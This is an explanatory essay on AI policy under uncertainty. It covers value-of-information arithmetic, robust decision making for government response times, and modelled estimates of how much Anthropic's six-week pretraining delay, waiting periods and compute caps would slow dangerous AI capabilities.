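Even if the precaution costs 10, the government only needs to know whether p is above 0.2. Suppose a study is equally likely to move the government's estimate of p to 0.1 or to 0.6. Without the study, p is 0.35 and the precaution gains 7.5 on average. With the study, the government would buy the precaution only if the estimate rose to 0.6, for an average gain of 10. The study is therefore worth up to 2.5. If the precaution cost 2, the study would be worth nothing, because the government would buy the precaution whatever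 the study found.

If no study is possible, a government that uses a range needs a rule for acting on it. A government that plans for the highest probability in the range would pay up to 30 for the precaution. It would pay up to 17.5 if it used the midpoint, and no more than 5 if it required the precaution to be worthwhile at every probability in the range. The choice depends on how cautious the government wants to be, so more evidence about AI can't settle it.

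Uncertainty about the loss can matter as much as uncertainty about p. At a cost of 10, a loss of 20 would raise the break-even probability to 1, and a loss of 1,000 would lower it to 0.02.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a more realistic example. In Gan's model, an AI company wants more compute for safety research and can take it from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research delays the better services that customers would get at the end of the takeoff period. The company should take all the compute from customers if those services are valuable enough, and take some from capability research as well if their value is below a certain threshold.

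This threshold doesn't change when Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, so the company can choose the source of compute without settling on a probability. The probability matters more for deciding how much to spend, because taking compute from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points in the first case (from 75 to 51 percent) and by 11 in the second (from 25 to 14 percent). The threshold does depend on the cost of delay and on how much safety researchers learn with more time, so measuring those would be more useful for choosing the source of compute.

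### Searching for the conditions in which a plan fails

An analyst can also start from a plan and look for the futures in which it goes wrong. Lempert and colleagues suggest that decision-makers stop asking "What will the long-term future bring?" and ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the method robust decision making. It usually has four steps:

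1. Choose one or more plans to test.
2. Run each plan through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Find the combinations in which a plan does badly, and describe what they have in common.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, or choose warning signs that would trigger a change later.

Probabilities come in late, when decision-makers ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to worry about.

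For example, suppose a government relies on outside evaluators who report every six months, and it needs another three months to act. In the worst case, it responds nine months after AI progress takes off. Say the plan fails if AI makes three years of progress, a 1,000-fold gain, before the government responds. A faster plan uses monthly reports and allows one month to act, so the longest delay is two months.

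The conditions for failure follow from the standard law of research progress if β = 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months before any initial speed-up is applied.

| r | Slower plan fails if the initial speed-up exceeds | Faster plan fails if the initial speed-up exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 times | 49 times |
| 0.8 | 6.2 times | 28 times |
| 1 | 4.4 times | 20 times |
| 1.2 | 3.3 times | 15 times |
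| 2 | 1.5 times | 6.6 times |

At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8, the slower plan fails at every r in the table except 0.5, while the faster plan fails only at an r of 2. Forecasters who disagree about whether r is above 1 can therefore agree that the government should be able to respond faster, if the extra reports cost little.

Assigning probabilities shows how much safer the faster plan is. If the distribution over Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32 is log-uniform, then at an r of 1.2 the slower plan fails in 82 percent of cases and the faster one in 27 percent.

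Robust decision making still requires judgment. The analysis can find only failures that the model can produce, and this model doesn't include the possibility that evaluators overlook a dangerous ability. Almost any plan also fails in some conceivable future, so analysts have to decide which futures are too far-fetched to count. That decision is a judgment about probability, even if nobody writes down a number.

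### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. His main reasons, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

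Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a much smaller effect on the pace of AI. In the AI Futures Project's modeling, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The estimate of two to three days is small because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Staff and AI systems can keep improving algorithms during the six weeks and use the improvements when training starts. If all progress stopped, dangerous capabilities would arrive about six weeks later, or somewhat sooner than that if the company kept adding chips. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the estimate implies that the company loses only that share of six weeks' progress by delaying.

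That share would be higher if researchers needed the new model to test their ideas or do their work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that a related policy has a small effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. This explanation would not hold if the next model were much better. The estimate also covers only the delay in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company further.

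Forecasters have used the AI Futures Project's modeling to estimate the effects of several ways to slow AI down. Two are waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Another limits the share of compute that companies may use for capability research, as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes.

| Policy | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
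| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks to AI that outperforms top experts | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months to AI that outperforms top experts | Lifland |
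| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model. Lifland's figures for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If companies had to wait only after major releases, the delay would be shorter. The similar results from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock don't independently support each other, because they come from the same group's model.

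That model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that its makers now infer from METR's findings, but its estimate of the delay could be nearly right even if its forecast date is wrong by a year. The estimated delay is the difference between two runs of the model, one with the policy and one without, and many errors shift both runs by about the same amount and mostly cancel. But an error in how the model treats pretraining would affect mainly the run with the policy, so researchers should test that part first. They could vary how much research depends on having a new model and see how much that dependence must increase before the estimated delay of two to three days becomes two to three weeks.

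Some comparisons hold even if that part of the model is badly wrong. A six-week delay in pretraining can hardly postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than six weeks, far less than the year that Larsen and Dean estimate for their cap. How it compares with a 14-day waiting period is less certain, because both could plausibly postpone those capabilities by a few weeks.

Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the next model's weights, which the figure of two to three days also doesn't measure. That protection depends on how much Anthropic can improve its security before January. Under most assumptions, six weeks without a training run would give governments little extra time before dangerous AI arrives.
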